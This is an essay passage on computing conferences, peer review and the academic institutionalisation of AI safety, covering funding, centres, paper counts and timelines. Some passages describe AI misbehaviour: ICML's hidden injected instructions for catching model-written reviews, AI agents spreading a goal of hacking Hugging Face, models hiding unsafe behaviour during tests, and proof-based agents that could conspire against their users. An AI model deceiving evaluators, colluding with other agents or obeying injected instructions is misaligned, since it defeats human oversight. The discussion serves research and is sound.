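For the 414 papers that the conference accepted, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' confidence in their judgement predicted citations better, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers surer and makes a paper easier to use. Among the rejected papers, scores correlated weakly with citations, at 0.22. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

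Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Other conferences and journals had published 427 of those 680, often within months. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the papers the conference accepted. Rejection had only delayed the published papers, but a six-month delay can matter to somebody whose tenure case is due. Cortes and Lawrence advised universities and companies to be very wary of counting papers at top conferences when judging researchers, which is similar to the 1999 memo's advice about counting journal articles.

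### Machine-written papers and reviews

AI conferences grew larger rather than more numerous, roughly as Vardi had advised, but they kept rejecting about three quarters of submissions. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions in 2025, nearly 13 times as many as in 2014. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received about 29,000 for its January 2026 conference. If every submission gets three reviews and a quarter are accepted, a conference needs twelve reviews for each paper it publishes, three times as many as Rice thought an average paper needed.

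Language models have made papers quicker to write and given tired reviewers a way to avoid writing reviews themselves. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined papers and reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It classified about 21% of some 75,800 reviews as entirely machine-written, but only about 1% of the papers. The company has an interest in finding a problem, and its software can't detect whether a reviewer read the paper before having a model write the review. Still, if the figure for reviews is even roughly right, Barak's *Y* has fallen just as *X* has risen sharply.

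Conference organisers have started to punish reviewers who break rules against using language models. The International Conference on Machine Learning let reviewers for its 2026 meeting choose between a rule that banned language models and one that allowed some use. It then hid instructions in the submitted files that a model would follow but a human reader would not notice. The conference found that several hundred reviewers had used a model after agreeing to the ban, and it rejected about 500 papers connected with them. The penalty worked because most reviewers at these conferences are also authors, but it meant that some papers were rejected for reasons unrelated to their contents.

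Fortnow and Vardi had hoped that online archives would take over spreading results quickly. The main one, arXiv, checks papers only lightly and does not referee them. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and language models had made them very easy to produce. Ordinary research papers could still be posted without peer review, but for review articles and position papers the archive now relied on the overworked reviewers whose role it was supposed to reduce.

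"Reversing the Fossilization of Computer Science Conferences", a blog post at *Communications of the ACM*, suggested that conferences risked becoming irrelevant because important work no longer needed them. Its two examples were the original paper on bitcoin and "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the design behind today's language models. The first is a fair example, but the second was published at a conference, NeurIPS, in 2017.

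### Conferences that are also journals

Some research communities have tried to combine conferences with journals. Database researchers did this first with the VLDB conference, whose papers go through a journal's reviewing process before their authors present them. ECML/PKDD (2012), a European machine-learning conference, considered a similar track with two existing journals, which would let authors submit at any time of year and revise a paper before the final decision. Barak preferred that the conference choose the interesting papers and a journal then accept them automatically, so that the journal's referees could concentrate on checking and improving them.

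Since 2017 the ACM has instead published the papers of several leading conferences, including those on programming languages, as issues of a journal, so candidates for tenure can list them as journal articles. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, comes closer to Terry's proposal. Its referees judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but not whether the work is important. Some of its papers are selected for presentation at the large machine-learning conferences.

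These arrangements can reduce the number of reviewers a paper needs, though they do not increase the supply of reviewers. A journal that asks for changes can send the revised paper to the same three reviewers, whereas a paper rejected by a conference may need a dozen new ones before it is published.

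## What AI safety has built in universities so far

NeurIPS and the other large machine-learning conferences now publish hundreds of papers a year on AI safety, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. People disagree about what the field covers. Some include mainly the danger that very capable systems will escape human control or help somebody build a weapon. Others also include unfair decisions, lost privacy and chatbots that make a user's illness worse. Any count of the field's papers or people depends heavily on the definition used.

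For decades AI safety consisted of scattered essays. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. The first organisations to work on the problem full time were small and had few ties to computer science departments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, was founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, part of the philosophy faculty, was founded in 2005.

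Machine-learning researchers took more interest in AI safety after 2016, when a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described problems that people could study with existing systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that nobody had told it to avoid. AI companies set up safety teams, and in November 2023 the British and American governments each announced a safety institute. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had recruited over 100 technical staff by August 2026, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*.

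### Centres and posts

No university appears to have a department of AI safety. Several have centres, whose professors hold their posts in departments of other subjects. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at Berkeley in 2016, lists ten professors on its *Our People* page. Most are computer scientists and two are psychologists. Four of the ten work at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. The list is slightly out of date, since it describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Stuart Russell, the centre's founder, holds a chair named partly after Lotfi Zadeh, in the department where Zadeh made room for computer science in the 1960s.

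The Stanford Center for AI Safety is larger. Stanford's *Our People* lists three directors, 18 affiliated professors and 39 graduate students. Two of the directors are in aeronautics and astronautics, and the affiliated professors include a psychiatrist and a specialist in infectious diseases. Four of the students work on navigation on or around the Moon. Only two students describe their subject as AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An engineer would reasonably call making lunar navigation reliable safety research, but it is probably not what most funders of AI safety have in mind. The 39 students therefore can't all be counted as training for the field.

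None of the professors at either centre has a post in the centre alone, so other departments decide whom to appoint and promote. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute suggests how much this can matter. According to the institute's closing statement, which gives only its side, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020, and later decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute's many admirers and donors outside Oxford couldn't keep it open, and it closed in April 2024.

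Funding for centres also tends to be temporary. Northwestern University opened a Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence in 2022 with $7 million from an institute at Underwriters Laboratories, an organisation best known for testing product safety. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022) reported that the commitment was for three years.

Universities can create permanent posts in AI quickly when they want to. Ohio State (2025) announced that it would hire 100 professors with expertise in AI, with the first starting in autumn 2026. Each will join a group on the foundations of AI, its applications, or "Responsible AI and Cybersecurity". Some people in the third group may well work on AI safety, but they could also work on other security problems, such as protecting hospital records. Nobody seems to have counted how many professors worldwide were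 hired specifically for AI safety.

### Doctoral students, courses and a textbook

A student who wants to write a dissertation on AI safety usually has to find a sympathetic supervisor in an existing department. The careers charity 80,000 Hours keeps a list called *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, which had nearly 60 entries in February 2025, including professors at Harvard, MIT and Princeton. The list is a guide for applicants rather than a full count of supervisors, and a professor on it may have one student working on safety or ten.

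Outside money can pay for such students. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, offers doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Applicants still need a mentor at a university. The institute also funds graduate students and postdocs through their professors. Britain has gone a little further by funding whole doctoral centres, including one in safe and trusted AI that King's College London and Imperial College London started in 2019.

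No one can say how many doctorates in AI safety universities award each year, because the degree is normally in computer science or another established subject. Purdue's historians had the same problem with doctorates from the 1960s, which did not name a department, but they could look up a few dozen graduates one at a time.

Students have had a textbook since 2024, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Only part of it is about machine learning. Other chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, government regulation, and situations in which competitors all take risks that none would choose alone. Teaching the whole book would require knowing a good deal about several subjects.

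Some universities also teach AI safety courses, but there is no reliable count of them. Boaz Barak, the theorist who defended computing conferences in 2016, taught one at Harvard in autumn 2025. Many people learn the subject outside universities. The best-known training programme, MATS, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for a few months but does not award degrees.

### How many papers there are

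The best evidence on publications comes from a language model that was used to classify every paper accepted since 2019 by NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Conference on Learning Representations. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
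|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold in seven years. The conferences also grew, so safety's share of papers rose less, about 25-fold. The exact figures are uncertain because an abstract doesn't always make clear whether a paper is about safety, fairness or ordinary reliability, and authors may have learned to mention safety more often. Neither problem seems large enough to explain this much growth.

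More than a quarter of the safety papers, 657, were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 were on training models to behave as intended. Some of the field's more distinctive topics hardly appeared. Nine papers were on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Five were on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result.

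People do work on these topics, but they often publish in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which the count left out. A tenure committee that looked only at the main conferences would miss much of what a specialist in control had read or written. There is no comparable count for these outlets, and one would be hard to make because a blog post can be anything from a passing thought to a year's experiments.

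The language model also checked the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with full text available. MATS, a programme that gives no degrees, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The companies look more important when counting every paper with at least one of their employees among the authors. Google DeepMind then has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

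Most safety papers now come from people with no visible connection to these organisations. Five of the nine papers had such a connection in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Many of the other authors presumably work in universities and think of themselves as machine-learning researchers. This is a guess, because the count did not sort papers by university and probably missed about a tenth of the connections.

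### Conferences of its own, and a society

AI safety researchers also have some meetings where they don't have to compete with the rest of machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a special track on alignment, with its own reviewers, at its January 2026 conference in Singapore (Lancaster University, *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)*, 2026). AAAI and the ACM also run an older conference on AI, ethics and society. According to AAAI (2026), its ninth meeting took place in Malmö in October, and its organisers come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences and philosophy.

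The nearest thing to a professional society is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). A steering committee under Stuart Russell began planning it in May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined it. Its council works on community, research, policy and education. In February 2026 Russell told a meeting in New Delhi that the association had several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

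Those are impressive numbers for a society less than two years old, but many members are not researchers. Its council includes CDAC Network's director and people from software companies, a research institute and a children's charity. The ACM's founders also wanted to bring together everyone interested in computers, and academics came to dominate it later.

IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. More than 1,300 people registered for the second, and Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that over 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. In July 2026, IASEAI published the proceedings, which contain 58 papers. One tests whether advanced models can act stealthily, another compares AI companies' environmental promises with their actual impact, and a third predicts foot complications in diabetic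 patients in Ontario. Someone qualified to review the first paper might have little expertise in the subject of the third.

### Governments, companies and donors

The clearest example of a public programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were also backers, so some of the money came from companies whose systems the researchers may criticise.

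The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government said the winning projects were spread over eight countries. The recipients include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford group that is trying to make the results of training more predictable.

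Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. That can pay for a few researchers for two or three years, but not a permanent post. In February the institute said that a second round would open in the summer. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A department that had planned to hire with second-round money would have had to change its plans.

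The institute's other programmes are smaller. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect hospitals, financial markets and other important systems from AI-related risks, and UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications. Its Challenge Fund offers universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calls Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Authors thanked it in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences, and thanked the next most frequent private donor, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. Acknowledgements don't show how much a donor gave, and companies don't generally publish what they spend on safety research, so there is no reliable total for the field's funding.

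### Where the researchers work

A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organisations, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. Only about 130 of the technical staff, roughly a fifth, were in university groups.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. The count left out people who study safety without belonging to a group known for it, which probably affects universities most. It also listed ten people at Berkeley's centre, though a researcher there thought there were about 18. But it may have missed company staff too, since it listed 40 people at Anthropic, which seems low for a company where *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists at least eight safety teams. The universities' share could therefore be larger or smaller than a fifth.

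In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of modern machine learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio accepted that company staff have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the company's aim of releasing the next model.

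Bengio probably would not have written this if he thought that most of the people he wanted were already in universities. He was also recruiting, and he told his readers that LawZero and groups like it were short of time and people. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit outside the university system, in 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, which is several times the value of the Alignment Project's first round.

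Some researchers had already left AI companies. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He moved to METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe the companies' systems are, rather than returning to a university.

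## Which of these moves AI safety could repeat

Computing researchers made several moves to become independent, and they did not need to make them all at once. Researchers at Harvard proved important theorems without a computer science department, and Purdue had a department for years before its systems students had a suitable examination. AI safety researchers could therefore copy some moves and skip others. But each move worked in computing because of a particular condition, which AI safety may not meet.

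### Phenomena and goals

In their 1967 letter, Newell, Perlis and Simon defined computer science by pointing at computers. This worked, as far as it did, because anybody could see that computers existed and that studying them led to more questions about them. AI safety researchers can point at an event from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, they got this goal from another AI agent, not a person. It isn't obvious which existing science should explain how a goal spreads like that.

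Most definitions of AI safety, however, name a goal. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI systems. Whether a project qualifies then depends on why someone does it. A tool for looking inside a model is AI safety if its maker wants to catch deception, but ordinary machine learning if the maker wants better accuracy, even if the code is identical. A tenure committee would find this definition hard to apply because it has no good way to judge the maker's motive. Brooks's distinction between science and engineering had the same odd result, since the classification of his experiment with inventory managers depended on why he ran it.

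A field defined by a goal can still be a discipline, as medicine is. But AI safety has no profession comparable to medicine, where the law restricts who can practise and hospitals will hire doctors however professors define the field.

Some of the objections from 1967 also apply to AI safety. A sceptic could say that companies make AI systems, so a harmful one is just a faulty product that its engineers should fix. This is less convincing than the old complaint that computers are artificial, because programmers in 1967 had written the programs they were trying to explain. Levine points out that today's AI engineers can often understand a system's reasoning only by reading the text it produces along the way, and newer models can increasingly reason without producing any.

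The objection that nobody has settled what AI safety covers has become stronger. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes protection from discrimination under safety, with the California bill SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different communities share without agreeing on a definition. That helps them work together on a law or a conference, but a department with one post to fill has to decide which kind of safety it wants.

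### Whether it is only machine learning

Critics once told computer scientists that their subject was only a branch of mathematics or electronics. AI safety researchers now hear that theirs is only a branch of machine learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research".

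There is a good case for keeping AI safety within machine learning, because anyone who wants to make a model safer has to know how to train one. Separation also causes problems, some of which are already visible. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that natural language processing researchers are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability ignore the main conferences and reinvent existing methods. Berkeley's two computing departments similarly duplicated each other's work. If checking for danger is a normal part of building AI, as it is of building bridges, every machine-learning student should learn to do it. A separate department might encourage everyone else to leave safety to the specialists.

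The 1967 letter replied that no existing science covered all the phenomena of computers. That argument doesn't help AI safety much, because machine learning could expand to cover the new phenomena. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a better argument for a field with its own standards. Machine-learning researchers usually show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when somebody is trying to make it, and care most about the worst case.

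This is much harder to show. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it actually gave in to 0.3% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would still be

0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 5%

so the test can't comfortably rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. If people sent the model a million such requests, that rate would mean 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Navaie warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so that even a pass could be a sign of deception.

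Navaie is right that a high average score is poor evidence of safety. But computer security researchers study deliberate attacks and complexity theorists study worst cases, and both work in computer science departments. They have their own conferences, with reviewers who understand their standards. Navaie's argument supports giving AI safety researchers such conferences and reviewers, which is a smaller step than giving them a department.

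Other researchers want a wider field that includes engineering, ethics and policy. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023, and sorted them by the risks they addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that make a system unreliable. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included some papers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They conclude that AI safety continues the work engineers have long done to make aircraft and medicines safe. They think that treating it mainly as a defence against extinction puts off people who would otherwise help.

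Their method partly produced this result. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which was bound to find many papers about noisy data, and they left out the online forums where people most often discuss extinction. The review still shows that much relevant work exists outside the community most people associate with AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a wide field that covers bias, privacy and economic harm, but they deny that it is a branch of safety engineering.

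That community's culture is another argument for a wide field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces it to ideas such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Members meet on web forums, get career advice from each other's organisations, forecast AI progress and run prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand the culture before they can evaluate those claims.

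One reply is that a belief can be true even if the people who hold it are all friends. Another is that closeness saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that taking on people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. The community has also become a smaller part of the field, since most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now come from people with no visible connection to it. Ahmed and colleagues' description probably fits the forums and the funders better than the researchers who write those papers.

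### A department and its money

Forsythe needed a separate department because Stanford's mathematicians did not want to appoint people like McCarthy. Stanford could create one fairly easily because universities were expanding. AI safety researchers have met similar resistance. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

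But Saphra also says that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in academic computer science. If existing departments are keen to hire safety researchers, those researchers have less reason to leave, as MIT's computer scientists found in 1974. Departments will probably welcome some safety researchers more than others. Someone who studies the inside of language models looks like a machine-learning researcher, just as a numerical analyst looked like a mathematician. A philosopher who studies how AI companies report accidents might have as much trouble with a machine-learning hiring committee as McCarthy had with the mathematicians.

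Funding is a bigger problem because so much of it comes from a few donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which also pays for most of Transformer's work, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. Computing sometimes depended on a few sponsors too. Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science Research Review* (1966) names just two sources of support, the Defense Department's research agency and the Mellon family with its foundation.

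Mellon's gift, however, included a permanent professorship. A donor who pays for three years of research can change plans or run out of money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to AI safety and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved the same year, after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. A university that had relied on his promises to create permanent posts would have had to find the salaries itself. Donors could avoid this by endowing professorships.

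An AI safety department would also lack the best AI models to study. A computer science department in the 1960s could use the university's computer, which was much like the ones companies had. Training a leading AI model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

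AI companies could give academics access to their models, much as IBM gave universities computers in return for teaching. But an AI company can cut off access at any time, for instance if a professor criticises the company, while IBM could not easily take back a computer. The gap in access between company employees and academics may be smaller than many researchers believe, since Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

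Companies also limit what their researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Tenured professors do not have to go through such a review, but some critics doubt that universities are as independent as this suggests. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a journal issue that included work by Ahmed argued that a small group of rich industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If that is right, it is a reason to put at least some AI safety researchers outside computer science departments.

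### Examinations and a standard course

Purdue's systems students needed a different examination because the mathematicians' one covered a lot that they would never use. Students of AI regulation could make the same complaint about an examination in machine learning, but students of interpretability would have little reason to. So AI safety hardly needs its own examination unless the field is defined broadly enough to include regulation. In that case, examiners would struggle to agree on what to require, such as whether an interpretability student should fail for not knowing discrimination law.

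AI safety already has some tests of admission outside universities. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The moderators of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, ask new members to earn the trust of existing ones by posting good work on a sister site, LessWrong, and do not consider a job in alignment enough. These tests select people the current members respect, as the Purdue mathematicians' examination did. Forsythe, by contrast, published Stanford's syllabuses, so anybody could see what a student had to know.

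A model curriculum might be easier to produce. The ACM's committee succeeded in 1968 because it could copy existing courses and had the backing of a large society. AI safety has some courses, a textbook and a young society. The committee also had no agreed definition of computer science, so it outlined the subject instead. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight kinds of risk could be the start of a similar outline for AI safety.

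But the people who would have to teach from the map seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to assess 3,555 papers from both sides and classified 95.4% of them as not engaging with the other side.

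These figures may exaggerate the hostility. Most papers about compilers never mentioned numerical analysis, yet the two subjects shared a department. Only 32 of the 3,555 papers tried to discredit the other side. Roytburg and Miller also found that 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. A joint course is possible, but the people who would teach it have so far had little reason to talk to each other, and somebody would have to persuade them to do it.

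The courses might also become outdated quickly. A student who learned in 1968 how to store a tree data structure in memory could still use that knowledge decades later, but a course on the weaknesses of this year's models might be out of date before the student graduates. It would be safer to build the curriculum around things that change slowly, such as how to design a test or estimate the chance of a rare failure.

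Nobody knows how many students would want a whole degree in AI safety. Saphra says that academia is "not hurting for students", and MATS has far more applicants than places, but these people want to do research. Computer science departments grew because undergraduates wanted programming jobs, and those students gave deans a reason to pay for more professors. AI safety employs perhaps a few thousand people, and enrolment in computing is falling. A degree in AI safety might attract students who are leaving computer science, or they might find it too narrow.

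### Theorems about AI agents

Theory gave computer science results that a sceptical mathematician could check. Levine, who is trying to interest mathematicians in AI safety, has collected theorems and open problems that might do the same for AI safety. One of the theorems is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

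Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would not cooperate if the other program's code had a single extra space. FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb solves the problem. Write □*φ* for "there is a proof of *φ*". Löb's theorem says that if ordinary arithmetic can prove

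□*φ* → *φ*

then it can also prove *φ* itself. Now let *φ* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of *φ*, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes *φ* true. Arithmetic can prove this much just from the programs' code, so it can prove □*φ* → *φ*. By Löb's theorem it can prove *φ*, and the two FairBots find that proof and cooperate. FairBot is also hard to cheat. As long as arithmetic proves only true things about the programs, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

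A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed that FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists the question of how high the limit must be as an open problem. Researchers have already checked proofs of this kind in Lean.

This is good mathematics, and it bears on safety because AI agents that understood each other so well could also conspire against the people they work for. But companies do not yet run agents that decide what to do by proving theorems about each other, so the work is about where complexity theory was in 1965. Hartmanis and Stearns had proved theorems about sequences that nobody needed to compute, and their subject became important to other people only after Cook and Karp connected it to practical problems.

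The harder problem is stating what to prove. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians but might correctly prove something weaker than the mathematician meant. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised this problem about payroll programs in 1979, and "harm" is much harder to specify than a payroll. Levine chose three properties that mathematicians might be able to define: whether people can understand a system's internal workings, whether they can steer it, and whether it cooperates. Levine admits that many safety researchers think these leave out something essential.

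A formal core might not make AI safety a separate field. Levine regrets that mathematicians treated complexity theory and numerical analysis as other people's subjects, and hopes they won't do the same with AI safety. Computer science had its own departments before it had mathematicians' respect, so AI safety researchers don't need to wait for theorems before asking for academic posts.

### Credit for work outside conferences

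Computer scientists were able to persuade universities to count conference papers because several experts had reviewed each one and the association of department heads endorsed the practice. Safety researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences already benefit from this, but those who publish on forums or in company reports would need a new rule for their work to count.

Krueger once listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit research group Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Computer scientists had said much the same about journals, but they replaced slow reviews with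 faster ones, while a forum post may get no formal review at all. Readers may comment on it carefully, but a tenure committee cannot tell whether they did.

Some evidence suggests that safety research needs more checking. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break the system in support of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations properly. This was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the sample was small enough that the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

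Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that funders and conferences could use to rate how well researchers support a claim about safety. In a trial on eight papers, the scores had a reliability of 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A department could use a similar system to give credit for work that rarely leads to a prestigious paper, such as repeating another group's safety test. This would be closer to the spirit of the 1994 report on experimental computer scientists than counting blog posts, because the report recommended that committees judge work by its quality rather than by where it appeared.

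The committee would still need letters from experts who could be frank. The 1999 memo recommended asking competitors and people in companies. In AI safety, many of the obvious experts have worked together, share a funder, or live with each other's colleagues. A university could ask researchers in security or aviation safety to write some of the letters, though they would need time to learn about AI.

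### Ten years at Purdue

Purdue set up its committee on computing in 1959, and its department got its own budget in 1969. A university that created a committee on AI safety in 2027 and moved at the same speed would have this timetable:

| Step | Purdue | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| University sets up a committee | 1959 | 2027 |
| Department opens | 1962 | 2030 |
| First doctorates | 1966 | 2034 |
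| Department gets its own budget | 1969 | 2037 |

Founding a new department may be too slow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He bases this on the speed of recent progress in mathematics and on signs that AI is already accelerating AI research. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Patel is right, the new department would open at about the time AI matched or surpassed its professors, and its first doctoral students would graduate four years later.

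Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems more capable than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about what happens when AI systems do AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to help produce the next, making progress much faster. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for this.

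Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By then the department would have had its own budget for three years, and its first graduates would have been working for six. That is long enough to be useful, but Erdil thinks there is an even chance that full automation will arrive sooner.

A determined university could move faster than Purdue, which gave its department independence in stages. Carnegie set up its department in about the same year that it got Mellon's money. Some other moves take even less time. Stanford began setting its own qualifying examinations in the year its department opened, and the ACM published a preliminary curriculum three years after first forming a group to work on one. A computer science department that took Patel's forecast seriously could add safety to its examinations and change its tenure guidelines within a year or two, without needing a new building.

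AI may also change the role of researchers. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, though they are very good at solving problems that people give them. Patel replies that solving such problems is enough to transform AI research, where a better method counts even if nobody understands it. It may not be enough for AI safety, where people have yet to agree on what a system's goals are or what would count as proof that it is safe. If Ord is right, professors and students could still do useful work on those questions while AI did most of the proofs and experiments.

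In 1970 Forsythe defended computer science departments by saying he could not see how else universities could have started the research. AI safety researchers can't use that argument, because companies, non-profits and a government institute have already started AI safety research. A university would have to offer something those places lack. The best candidate is a permanent post whose holder can publish unfavourable findings about a company's model without losing a job or a grant, provided the company lets them test the model.
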